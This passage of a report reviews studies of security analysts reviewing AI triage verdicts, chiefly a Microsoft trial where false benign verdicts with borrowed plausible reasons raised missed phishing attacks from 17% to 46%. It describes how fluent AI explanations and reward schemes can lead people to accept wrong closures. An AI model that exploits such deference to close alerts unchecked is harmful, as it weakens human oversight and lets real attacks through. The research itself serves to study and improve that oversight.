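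The university study, unlike an exercise, can show what analysts write when they close real tickets. The Companion marked 40 of its 108 tickets as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same kind of alert, about a Cloudflare service that lets people make a device reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students often use such services, but this wasn't recorded in any system the Companion could search.

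Analysts also removed the Companion's stated uncertainty from 26 reports before filing them, though these were not necessarily the same 26 tickets. They may have been right to remove it, since they had information the Companion lacked. But an auditor or model reading such a report later won't see that uncertainty, and may not see the fact that justified the closure.

Even an accurate reason can mislead if the note is too short. In four of the university tickets, the firewall had already blocked suspicious incoming traffic, and the analysts closed the alerts as benign. In the exercise by Moosmann and colleagues, one analyst wrote "action was prevented, it is OK", which the researchers cite as an example of poor reasoning. A blocked connection from outside may need no further work, but one from an internal computer to an attacker's server suggests that the computer is already infected. A model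 that learned only that blocked activity is harmless would close the alerts in both cases.

Analysts' notes can also contain machine-written text, as with Elastic's agent. In the university study, 35 of the 108 closing reports used the Companion's text unchanged and another 63 used part of it.

The analysts' verdicts may not have been independent of the Companion either. Judging by the counts Banstola and colleagues published, analysts kept all 38 of the Companion's benign verdicts but downgraded eight of its 30 malicious ones. The benign verdicts may all have been correct, but nobody checked them separately. Three analysts handled 100 of the 108 tickets and chose which ones to give the Companion, so other teams might behave differently.

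## Do analysts perform better with explained detectors than with unexplained ones?

Nobody appears to have run an experiment that settles whether explanations improve the performance of working SOC analysts. In the closest study, people with experience of AI judged alerts about drones. Those who had explanations were right 71% to 74% of the time, compared with 62% for those who saw only the verdict. The gain seems to have come from accepting more correct verdicts, not from catching more wrong ones. Participants judged alerts they could see, not suppressed ones.

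### The comparison that would answer the question

An experiment could randomly assign analysts to two groups and give both the same 100 alerts, including the Singapore login, with the same triage model's verdicts and access to the same logs. Only one group would also see explanations for the verdicts. If that group makes better decisions, the explanations are the likely cause.

The model's verdicts need to include both false alarms and missed attacks. False alarms would show whether explanations save work, and missed attacks would show whether they help analysts catch the errors that matter in suppression. Adding a third group with no AI, to compare with the group that sees only the verdict, would show how much the verdict helps by itself. A study that compares explained verdicts only with no AI can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the verdict.

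Overall accuracy isn't enough either. Suppose the model is right about 90 of the 100 alerts, and analysts accept 80% of its verdicts regardless of whether they are right. They make 74 correct decisions, 72 by accepting right verdicts and two by rejecting wrong ones. If a fluent explanation persuades them to accept 95%, they make 86 correct decisions. Accuracy rises by 12 percentage points, but the analysts catch only 5% of the model's errors instead of 20%.

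### Drone alerts with a verdict, a dashboard or a chat

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the ideal design. The researchers divided 57 people evenly into three groups. Participants needed experience with AI or machine learning, but security experience was not required. Everyone judged the same 20 alerts about possible attacks on drones, each with a verdict from an XGBoost model. The researchers chose the alerts so that 14 verdicts were right and six were wrong, and so that the model's stated confidence did not indicate which were right.

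The first group saw only the verdict. The second had a dashboard with SHAP scores, counterfactuals, charts of how each input generally affects the model, and a tool for changing an input and rerunning the model. The third could ask a language model questions, which it answered from the same material. Each person gave a judgement before and after using the interface.

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat |
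|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Final decisions that matched the model | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Wrong first judgements corrected when the model was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Correct first judgements kept when the model was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Anyone who accepted all 20 verdicts would have scored 70%. People shown only the verdict scored lower, and people shown explanations scored slightly higher.

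The first two rows also indicate where the improvement came from. Suppose each final decision was simply to accept or reject the verdict. If a person accepts *x* of the 14 right verdicts and *y* of the six wrong ones, then *x* + *y* decisions match the model and *x* + 6 − *y* decisions are correct. Solving for the group averages gives:

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted (of 14) | 10.6 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
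| Wrong verdicts accepted (of 6) | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.8 |

By this calculation, the dashboard helped people accept correct verdicts and did not change how many wrong ones they accepted. The chat also helped people accept correct verdicts, but its users accepted slightly more wrong ones too.

The verdict-only group kept 57% of their correct first judgements, while the dashboard group kept 11%. This difference looks more alarming but is less certain, because it rests on at most six alerts per person, and fewer for anyone who initially agreed with the model. By the calculation above, the dashboard group still accepted no more wrong verdicts in the end, so the two groups' first judgements may have differed.

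Participants rated the chat a little more useful than the dashboard (4.10 against 3.90), although chat users were slightly less accurate. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a coherent story in plain language made the model's advice easier to accept without inspecting the data.

The second group may have done better partly because it had more evidence, not because it had explanations. Its dashboard included the drones' raw telemetry and packet logs, while the first group had only the verdict. The account of the procedure doesn't break down the six wrong verdicts by type. If all six were false positives, the experiment didn't test how analysts handle wrong benign verdicts.

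### Working analysts who rarely opened the explanation

*Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) reports a less encouraging result from a field trial. Researchers from Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research centre, added explanations to a tool that 11 analysts already used in their daily work. A model classified PDF files and documents with macros (small embedded programs) as malicious, benign or uncertain. At first the analysts had only that classification. Later they could also open a SHAP chart of the inputs that had influenced it most. They seldom used the charts, and their decisions did not become more accurate.

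The trial has the advantage of real analysts and real files. It is also one of the few that could have included files the model wrongly classified as benign. The team's security tools had overlapping criteria and often gave conflicting results, so a file that the model classified as benign could still reach an analyst if another tool had flagged it. But Nyre-Yu and colleagues set out to publish lessons about deployment rather than data on analysts' performance, and they don't count such cases separately.

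The result mostly concerns explanations that analysts did not read. They made their decisions in an incident tracking system that showed the model's classification, but the chart was in a different application. Opening it added a step to work that the team measured partly by speed. A chart beside the classification might have influenced decisions more, for better or worse. The analysts also judged different files before and after the change, and harder files in the second period could have hidden a small benefit.

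The same researchers had earlier tested explanations on a broader group of people. Participants often agreed with the model whatever the explanation showed, and the number of inputs listed in the explanation made no significant difference.

### Comparing one explanation with another

Several newer experiments gave every participant some kind of explanation, so they can show which design worked better, but not whether any design worked better than a verdict alone.

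In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) tested four designs for a security copilot, an AI assistant built into an analyst's tools. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each triaged 16 simulated alerts, four with each design. A language model wrote the reasons, which were two or three sentences long. The counterfactuals included sliders for testing other values, and the combined design showed a confidence bar that people could expand to read a reason.

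| Design | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload (0 to 100) | Decisions changed after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 12% |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 19% |
| Confidence with optional reason | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 23% |

The confidence display is the closest to an unexplained verdict, so the table suggests adding a reason helps. The gap between the first and last rows is 17 percentage points, or about 16 of the 96 decisions made with each design. However, Rajhans doesn't report how often the AI's recommendations were wrong. If most were right, a design that merely persuaded people to accept them would also have scored highest. The last column doesn't resolve this because it counts every change of mind, including those from a right answer to a wrong one.

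Participants spent about 20 seconds on each alert, which is enough to read an explanation but hardly enough to check it against a log. Rajhans also found that novices sometimes accepted the written reasons uncritically, while professionals preferred explanations they could manipulate. That difference would matter in a SOC where junior analysts see alerts first, but the published accuracy figures combine the two groups. Rajhans manages software engineers at Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products. Rajhans calls the resulting design advice preliminary because the sample was small.

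*ContextBuddy* (2025) tests a different kind of help, software that suggests which features of an alert an analyst should look at. In the user study, 13 people classified 12 alerts, four without ContextBuddy and four with each of two ways of using it. Only one of the 13 had used an intrusion detection system before. One way of using ContextBuddy raised accuracy from 65.4% to 86.5% and reduced the time people took to validate an alert by 24%. With the other, accuracy stayed at 65.4%.

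Correct decisions rose from 34 to 45 out of 52. This is promising for novices, but participants in the baseline condition also had SHAP explanations, so the study measures what well-chosen features add to an explanation. Each condition included one attack that the underlying classifier had labelled harmless, as few other experiments do. But participants received no recommended verdicts, so they had no wrong benign verdict to accept or resist. A separate part of the research used simulated analysts, and its results show only how the feature selection performs with software.

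The wording of an explanation can matter as much as its content. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, observed people working through a sequence of simulated alerts with an AI triage tool that was sometimes misleading. Participants were familiar with technical systems, though not all were SOC analysts. They accepted assertive recommendations more readily than hedged ones, and a run of confident recommendations led them to accept later ones with less scrutiny. If the same applies to closure notes, "normal business travel" would discourage checking more than "no sign of an attack in the sign-in log", even if both rested on the same evidence.

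Malamas and Koutras also report that people who met an error early kept overriding the tool after it had improved. This is harder to interpret, because they say everyone saw the same alerts in the same order and the same behaviour from the tool, so an early error would have reached every participant. They may be comparing people who noticed the error with people who didn't, in which case those who noticed it may have been more careful from the start. The paper gives neither the number of participants nor the tool's error rate, so its findings are better treated as ideas to test than as measured effects.

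### An AI assistant compared with no assistant

A much larger study found big improvements, but it tested a whole product. *Beyond the Hype* (2025), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, compares people investigating alerts by hand with people using Dropzone AI, a commercial product that investigates alerts automatically. The 148 participants had to decide whether each of two simulated cases needed further action. One case involved a publicly accessible storage folder on Amazon's cloud service, and the other involved failed logins to Entra, Microsoft's identity service.

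| | By hand | With Dropzone AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct conclusion, storage case | 68% | 97% |
| Correct conclusion, login case | 63% | 85% |
| Fall in completeness from first case to second | 29% | 16% |

These figures come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), which also reports that Dropzone's users finished 45% faster in one case and 61% faster in the other. The 22 and 29 points of extra accuracy are large enough to matter in practice, but their cause is unclear. Dropzone's users had the product's searches, evidence, conclusion and written explanation, while the other group had none of these. The Alliance mentions no group that saw the conclusion alone. An analyst who copied a correct conclusion without reading the reasons would have counted as accurate. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent (2025)*, a Microsoft trial with 167 analysts, can't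 separate the effect of the verdicts from the effect of the reasons either, because everyone who saw the agent's verdicts also saw its reasons.

The Alliance mentions no case in which Dropzone's conclusion was wrong, and a 97% score suggests it was right about the storage folder. Only two cases gave little opportunity to measure whether people catch the product's mistakes.

The Alliance scored each investigation against seven steps that experts considered necessary, and people working by hand left out more of them in the second case than in the first. The Alliance presents this as a sign of fatigue, but the second case was a different problem, which could also explain the drop. Word counts are even weaker evidence. Descriptions of the investigation steps became 27% shorter in the manual group and 7% longer among Dropzone's users, who may have been able to draw on the product's text.

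The study also has a commercial side. It compares one company's product with working by hand, and the Alliance's article on the results advises SOC leaders to add an AI analyst to their process. Neither that article nor the report's announcement names who paid for the research. This doesn't make the results wrong, but an independent study would be more informative if it compared the product with other products and with a verdict given without an explanation.

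### A simulation with no analysts in it

In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) report that a better display of confidence sharply reduces missed attacks, but this result comes from a simulation in which no person saw the displays. Each "interface" in the simulation is a rule for deciding which alerts to escalate and which to close.

The baseline rule escalates an alert if the model gives it at least a 50% probability of being an attack. The second rule represents analysts who trust raw confidence scores too much, and requires 70%. The third uses calibrated probabilities, which the researchers adjusted to match how often attacks actually occur, and a threshold based on the cost of each mistake. If closing an attack costs ten times as much as escalating harmless activity, escalating is cheaper whenever:

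10*p* > 1 − *p*

Here *p* is the probability of an attack, so the threshold is 1/11, or about 9.1%. By comparison, the reward scheme in Canale's training runs made closing an alert worthwhile whenever that probability was below 40%.

Chowdhury and Tanvir applied the rules to the scores of two classifiers on UNSW-NB15, a public set of labelled network traffic:

| Classifier | Threshold | Attacks closed | Harmless alerts escalated |
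|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 |
| Logistic regression | 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 |
| Logistic regression | 9.1%, calibrated | 2,286 | 20,396 |
| Random forest | 50% | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Random forest | 70% | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Random forest | 9.1%, calibrated | 77 | 18,007 |

The improvement comes mainly from a much lower threshold, which escalates more alerts of every kind. As a safety measure, the third rule also escalates any alert with a calibrated probability between 45% and 55%, where the model is unsure. This never changes a decision, because those alerts are already above the 9.1% threshold. Trusting raw confidence was also not consistently harmful. With the random forest, the 70% rule had a slightly lower total cost than the baseline.

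The simulation is still relevant to suppression because it counts the attacks that a rule would close and shows how strongly that count depends on the threshold. It doesn't show that analysts would follow the third rule if they saw calibrated confidence on a screen.

Chowdhury and Tanvir propose to test that with 25 people from a university and 15 practitioners. Each would judge the same alerts with three displays: a plain label, raw confidence, and calibrated confidence plus an uncertainty label and a recommendation. The plain label would provide the verdict-only condition that most other studies lack. But the third display changes several things at once, so the experiment couldn't show which change helped. The paper describes some of the recruitment in the past tense, but it reports no human results and lists the study as future work.

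### What can be credited to the explanations

| Study | What differed | Who took part | Attacks wrongly judged harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Verdict only, dashboard or chat | 57 people with AI experience | Six wrong verdicts, types not given |
| Nyre-Yu and colleagues | Before and after SHAP charts | 11 working analysts | Possible, not counted separately |
| Rajhans | Four explanation designs | 12 analysts and 12 students | Not specified |
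| *ContextBuddy* | Help with choosing features | 13 people, 12 new to intrusion detection | Yes, but no verdict recommended |
| Malamas and Koutras | Wording, confidence and early errors | Technical users, number not given | Not specified |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Whole product or manual work | 148 participants | None mentioned |
| Chowdhury and Tanvir | Escalation rule | Nobody | Yes, in simulation |

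Only the first two studies compared verdicts with and without explanations, and their results differ. In one, explanations improved accuracy among people who had a tutorial and were explicitly told to use the explanations to investigate. In the other, explanations made no measurable difference to busy professionals who could ignore them. Together, the two studies support the modest claim that explanations can lead people who read them to accept more verdicts. They don't establish that explanations help analysts tell right verdicts from wrong ones, and neither study isolates cases where the detector wrongly gave a benign verdict.

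Two experiments outside security included the missing comparison between explained and unexplained predictions, and they suggest why acceptance can change without a matching change in accuracy. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people made decisions about census and student data using either an AI's prediction alone or the prediction with a written explanation in one of three styles. The explanations had no significant effect on accuracy, but people followed the AI more often when its prediction came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. The most persuasive style did not increase reliance further, perhaps because people found it unconvincing.

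In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had two hundred people classify prices with help from an AI, and showed only some of them which features had influenced its recommendation. They studied how these explanations affected whether people gave up a correct judgement to follow a wrong recommendation. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer such mistakes. But people who saw the AI as transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with more mistakes. There was no comparable pattern when the AI was right.

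The researchers randomly varied whether participants saw explanations, but not participants' beliefs about trust and responsibility. The evidence that those beliefs caused the mistakes is therefore weaker than if the researchers had varied them too. People also have little to check an explanation of a price estimate against, whereas an analyst who doubts a closure can usually search a log.

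## Do analysts catch a wrong benign verdict when they are shown its reason?

Analysts often fail to catch a wrong benign verdict that comes with a reason. In the most direct test so far, analysts who saw such a verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts who worked without AI. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* reports the test, in which James Bono of Microsoft had 167 security analysts sort suspicious emails that employees had reported. Microsoft's product closes the emails its agent judges harmless, but the analysts in the trial reviewed those too, so the results are directly relevant to suppressed alerts, at least those that somebody later opens.

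### A false verdict with a borrowed reason

Bono started with 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders judged 11 of them malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono had to create its mistakes. To make a false benign verdict, Bono took a malicious email, changed the agent's verdict to harmless and attached a reason that fitted a harmless email of the same kind. For example, Bono paired a fake Microsoft 365 message with the reason for a genuine one. Bono also made sure that nothing in the borrowed reason obviously contradicted the email. Bono made ten false benign verdicts this way and five false malicious ones by the reverse method.

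A sample explanation for one of the agent's benign verdicts relies heavily on the absence of threats such as phishing, scams or malware. It also cites branding and unsubscribe options that fit a professional newsletter. It lists two reasons for doubt as well, that the recipient had never heard from the sender before and that the reputation of the sender's domain was unknown. Much of this explanation would apply equally well to a carefully made phishing email.

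Each analyst judged 25 emails:

| Email | Agent's verdict | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 4 |
| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | 1 |
| Harmless | Harmless | 19 |
| Malicious | Harmless (wrong) | 1 |

Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups. The first group, of 52 analysts, had no AI and saw the emails in random order. The other two groups saw the five emails with malicious verdicts first, then the 20 that the agent had cleared. One of these groups, of 59 analysts, got only this ordering and were not told that an AI had chosen it. The other 56 analysts also saw each verdict on the main screen and could open a text file with the reason. Bono told them that about 80% of malicious verdicts and 95% of benign ones were correct, which matched the rates in their queue.

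Every analyst could check a verdict against a folder containing a screenshot of the email, its source text, its links, pictures of the linked pages and safe copies of any attachments. Their pay depended on speed and accuracy, with four points for recognising a malicious email and one for a harmless one.

### More attacks missed, fewer false alarms

| | No AI | Verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|
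| Correct malicious verdicts: analysts called the email malicious | 82% | 88% |
| Wrong malicious verdicts: analysts called the email malicious | 48% | 54% |
| Correct benign verdicts: analysts called the email harmless | 65% | 86% |
| Wrong benign verdicts: analysts called the email harmless | 17% | 46% |

The analysts without AI never saw the verdicts, so their column shows how people judged the same kinds of email unaided. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts and reasons were significantly more likely to accept a benign verdict, whether it was right or wrong (last two rows). The differences for malicious verdicts were not statistically significant.

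One of the 20 cleared emails is an attack. Without AI, analysts would on average catch 0.83 attacks and raise 6.7 false alarms (35% of the 19 harmless emails). With the AI's verdicts and reasons, they would catch 0.54 attacks and raise 2.7 false alarms. They would therefore avoid about 14 false alarms for every extra attack missed. This trade might be fair for a scam email that nobody has clicked, but poor for a stolen administrator account.

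The verdicts and reasons seem to have made analysts readier to call an email harmless, without making them better at telling harmless emails from malicious ones. A standard measure separates the two effects:

d′ = z(share of attacks caught) − z(share of harmless emails flagged)

Here *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, and a d′ of zero means guessing. Without AI, d′ for the cleared emails is 0.95 − (−0.39), or 1.34. With verdicts and reasons, it is 0.10 − (−1.08), or 1.18. The trial is too small to tell whether a difference this small is real.

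Some of the misses may have been reasonable bets. An analyst who believed the 95% figure would start with a 5% chance that any cleared email was malicious. Under the trial's scoring, calling it malicious earned more on average only if

4*p* > 1 − *p*

where *p* is the probability that the email is malicious. That requires *p* to be above 20%, so a mild suspicion was not worth acting on. By this scoring, the analysts with verdicts and reasons actually did better on the 20 cleared emails, with an average of 18.5 points out of 23 against 15.7. A SOC that tells its reviewers how rarely the software is wrong, and rewards them for speed, gives them similar reasons not to look hard.

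### How far the result reaches

Each analyst saw only one wrongly cleared email, so the 46% and 17% represent about 26 of 56 people and nine of 52. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 12 to 46 percentage points. The trial is strong evidence that the miss rate rose, but the size of the increase remains uncertain.

The way Bono made the errors could bias the result in either direction. Bono removed the obvious conflicts, whereas a real wrong reason might contain a false statement that an analyst could catch. But the agent had originally recognised the attacks, and attacks that it misses may also be harder for people to spot.

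Phishing emails are also easier to review than most network alerts. Nearly everything an analyst needs is in one folder, whereas checking the Singapore login means searching several logs and knowing which ones are missing. Microsoft describes the agent that now handles some cloud and identity alerts as the same one that handles phishing, and Microsoft's documentation cites controlled evaluations of the phishing version. The trial did not cover the newer alert types.

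Bono's employer sells the agent, and Bono recommends the product's disputed practice of closing alerts it judges benign without anyone reading the verdicts. The high miss rate among human reviewers supports that practice.

### Large gains from a shorter queue

The paper's headline results are much more favourable to the agent. Analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 when perfect, rose by 77%. Bono calculated both figures as if the agent closed every email it judged harmless and analysts read only the rest, combining the analysts' decisions on the flagged emails with the agent's decisions on the others.

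| | No AI | Agent makes no errors | Agent's precision and recall are both 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Recall | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| F1 score | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

Precision is the share of emails called malicious that really are. It is necessarily perfect in the middle column because an analyst who reads only malicious emails can't raise a false alarm. About 12% of the original emails were malicious, so removing all the harmless ones makes malicious emails 8.5 times as common in the queue. Bono attributes 83% of the productivity gain to the shorter queue and 17% to the verdicts and reasons. If the agent is less accurate and 20% of emails are malicious, the gain falls from 6.5 times to 3.1 times.

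In the last column, recall is nine percentage points lower with AI than without it. The difference isn't statistically significant, and it shrinks to four points after adjusting for experience. Bono concludes that the productivity gains come without any loss of protection, but a trial of this size could easily miss a real loss.

Analysts with verdicts and reasons also spent about 2.8 minutes on each malicious email, compared with 1.9 for those without AI. (The paper labels these figures as seconds, but only minutes fit its totals.) Bono takes this as a sign that they did not accept malicious verdicts without checking them. But they saw most of the malicious emails first, while they were still getting used to the task, and that alone could have slowed them down.

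### The verdict alone may do much of the damage

No group in the trial received verdicts without reasons, and Bono doesn't report how many analysts opened the separate file that held the reason. The order of the emails could also have mattered, since analysts reached the cleared emails only after a run of mostly malicious ones. Bono doesn't publish the miss rate for the wrongly cleared email in the group that had only the ordering, which could have shown whether the order had an effect.

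Research on automation bias suggests that a verdict can mislead an analyst even without a stated reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of the bias: overlooking problems that a system fails to flag, and acting on its wrong advice. The case of the wrongly cleared email resembles the first form.

The closest medical parallel is *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), a study of chest X-rays. Six radiologists read the same 90 X-rays in four sessions, and the researchers analysed results from five of the radiologists. In three sessions the radiologists believed an AI had marked each image "normal" or "abnormal", but the researchers had chosen the labels and marked four cancers as normal. The labels came with no written reasons. The radiologists missed 2.7% of those cancers without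 labels and between 20.7% and 33.0% with the false "normal" label, depending on how the researchers presented the AI's results. These percentages are imprecise because five people reading four images make only 20 decisions per session, but the increase is about as large as in the phishing trial.

Unlike Bono's analysts, the radiologists also deferred to wrong labels of "abnormal". Unnecessary follow-up scans rose from 51.4% of those cases to between 80.5% and 86.0%. Bernstein and colleagues cite an older mammography study in which people found cancer in 46% of cases without software, but in only 21% when software had failed to mark the same cancers.

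A good track record can make the effect stronger. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for the most experienced. These comparisons don't include a group without AI, so they combine the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones.

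People may be less willing to defer to a machine when it makes an accusation. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people judged whether written statements were true, with help from a fictitious lie detector. The more confident the detector was, the further they departed from its judgment, especially when it called a statement a lie. Bono's phishing trial had a similar pattern, in that only benign verdicts clearly changed people's decisions. But the researchers suggest that people avoid calling someone a liar because of the social consequences, and flagging an email has few. A simpler explanation for Bono's result is that analysts had heard that benign verdicts were more reliable.

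### Do reasons make it worse?

Other experiments compare verdicts shown with and without a reason, which Bono's trial did not do. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated whether news headlines or trivia statements were true, then saw an AI's verdict and could change their rating. Half of them also saw a reason. For news headlines, a wrong verdict misled people more when it came with a reason. Reasons that did not logically support the verdict were less persuasive. The researchers had filtered the reasons for quality, much as Bono removed obvious conflicts, so both studies tested errors that sounded plausible.

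In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a language model. Adding an explanation raised agreement with correct answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with wrong ones from 78.2% to 82.8%. Adding links to sources, without an explanation, raised agreement with correct answers to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68.2%. People opened a link only about a quarter of the time, so some of the benefit may have come from just seeing that there were sources. Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had answered incorrectly.

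Showing the evidence on the same screen may keep explanations from leading people to accept wrong verdicts. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. They could open two documents behind the verdict with one click. Some people also saw a written explanation of the verdict, others saw an explanation of why the AI was uncertain, and the rest saw only the verdict and a confidence figure. The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used wrong verdicts.

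In a study of 101 radiologists, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared a diagnosis with little or no explanation, step-by-step reasoning, and a ranked list of five possible diagnoses. The table compares how often people followed wrong advice in the three studies that report it in this form:

| Study | Little or no explanation | With an explanation |
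|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Warren and colleagues | 35.5% | 39.5% (explaining the verdict), 32.1% (explaining the uncertainty) |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 30.6% | 30.4% (step by step), 80.0% (first of five diagnoses) |

The radiology row covers cases where both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong. The model made different errors in each format, so the radiologists did not always judge the same mistakes.

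Of the explanations, step-by-step reasoning had the best overall result, raising radiologists' diagnostic accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI and by 7.2 points compared with the plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. The table gives little support for this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about equally often with and without the reasoning. The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases against 75%. The reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but it had no significant benefit in cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format.

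Radiologists followed wrong first answers far more often with the ranked list, even though it looks like a careful comparison of alternatives, which should in principle help people question the first answer. A closure note that listed several innocent explanations for the Singapore login might similarly persuade a reviewer to accept a wrong benign verdict.

Two other experiments found no clear added harm from explanations. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), written analyses from a language model did not significantly change accuracy or over-reliance when people used an AI to predict incomes and reoffending. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and online workers on tutoring decisions. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions made more errors than people who worked without AI, whether or not the suggestions came with reasons.

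The verdict itself probably caused much of the increase in missed phishing emails, and a convincing reason may have added to it. Evidence that people can check seems to limit the harm a convincing reason adds, as Fok and Weld would expect, but it did not protect Bono's analysts from wrong verdicts. Those analysts had the evidence in a folder, and people without AI caught 83% of these attacks using the same evidence.

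One difference from the fact-checking study is that Bono's analysts had less to gain by checking. They believed that 19 of every 20 benign verdicts were right, and each check took time that could lower their pay. In the fact-checking study, half the verdicts were wrong, and participants could choose more research without having to do any. Even there, written explanations discouraged checking. Among people who saw only a verdict and a confidence figure, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups given explanations. Checking less did no harm in that study, perhaps because two short documents are easy to compare with an explanation. A reviewer who skips the one log that contradicts a closure note may miss the error.

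### Are professionals less easily misled?

Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from online workers with little reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine explanation studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence was much weaker where experts did tasks from their own field. The phishing trial is an important exception because its participants were security analysts paid to do a common SOC task.

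Some research suggests that training helps. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the United States Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. On easy items where the AI was wrong, the academy group had about 60% lower odds of following it. People were not randomly assigned to the groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways. In the tutoring study, when a plain AI label was wrong, 66.0% of tutors' answers were still wrong, compared with 75.5% for online workers.

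In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI's estimate. They abandoned a correct judgment for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not change this rate, but it made the resulting errors larger. The 7% isn't comparable with Bono's 46%, because the 560 assessments include all those where the AI was right. The experts also gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, which Bono's analysts did not.

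People also defer to other people. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a radiologist gave a second opinion on a mammogram after either an AI or another person had given the first. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI than if it came from a person. If a SOC replaced its triage agent with a junior analyst, reviewers might accept wrong closures even more readily.

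### What has reduced over-reliance

One option is to make wrong verdicts easier to correct. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. Analysts can accept a closure with one click, but reopening an alert usually means starting an investigation.

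Among the three X-ray sessions with AI, the miss rate was lowest when the AI drew a box around the suspicious area on each image it marked abnormal. The images it wrongly cleared had no box, so the boxes couldn't have pointed the radiologists to the cancers the AI missed. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved the radiologists effort on the marked images and left them more attention for the others. This session always came last, so practice could also explain the improvement. The radiologists also missed fewer of these cancers when they believed that the AI's label would not stay in the patient's record (26.7% against 33.0%), but that difference was not statistically significant. SOC software normally keeps the agent's verdict, and an analyst who overrules it leaves a record of the disagreement.

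General training in AI may not be enough to help people catch wrong advice. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult ChatGPT about six fictitious patients. Those who received advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct advice.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, had more success with warnings about individual cases. Seventy-two physicians who had trained in AI judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious errors in three cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points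 higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Bono's analysts had only the general kind of information, which gave them the same reason to trust all 20 benign verdicts. A reliable rating for each email could have directed their attention to the doubtful ones. But the physicians received both kinds of information together, so we can't tell from the trial whether the ratings caused the improvement. Three language models might also all make the same mistake about an unfamiliar attack.

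SOC practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) were more concerned about over-reliance than about invented evidence, and their main fear was that a model would let a real attack through. The study proposes an experiment in which senior and junior analysts would triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a language model. Researchers would vary the model's reasoning, sources and confidence.

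## How can a security team measure what it has suppressed?

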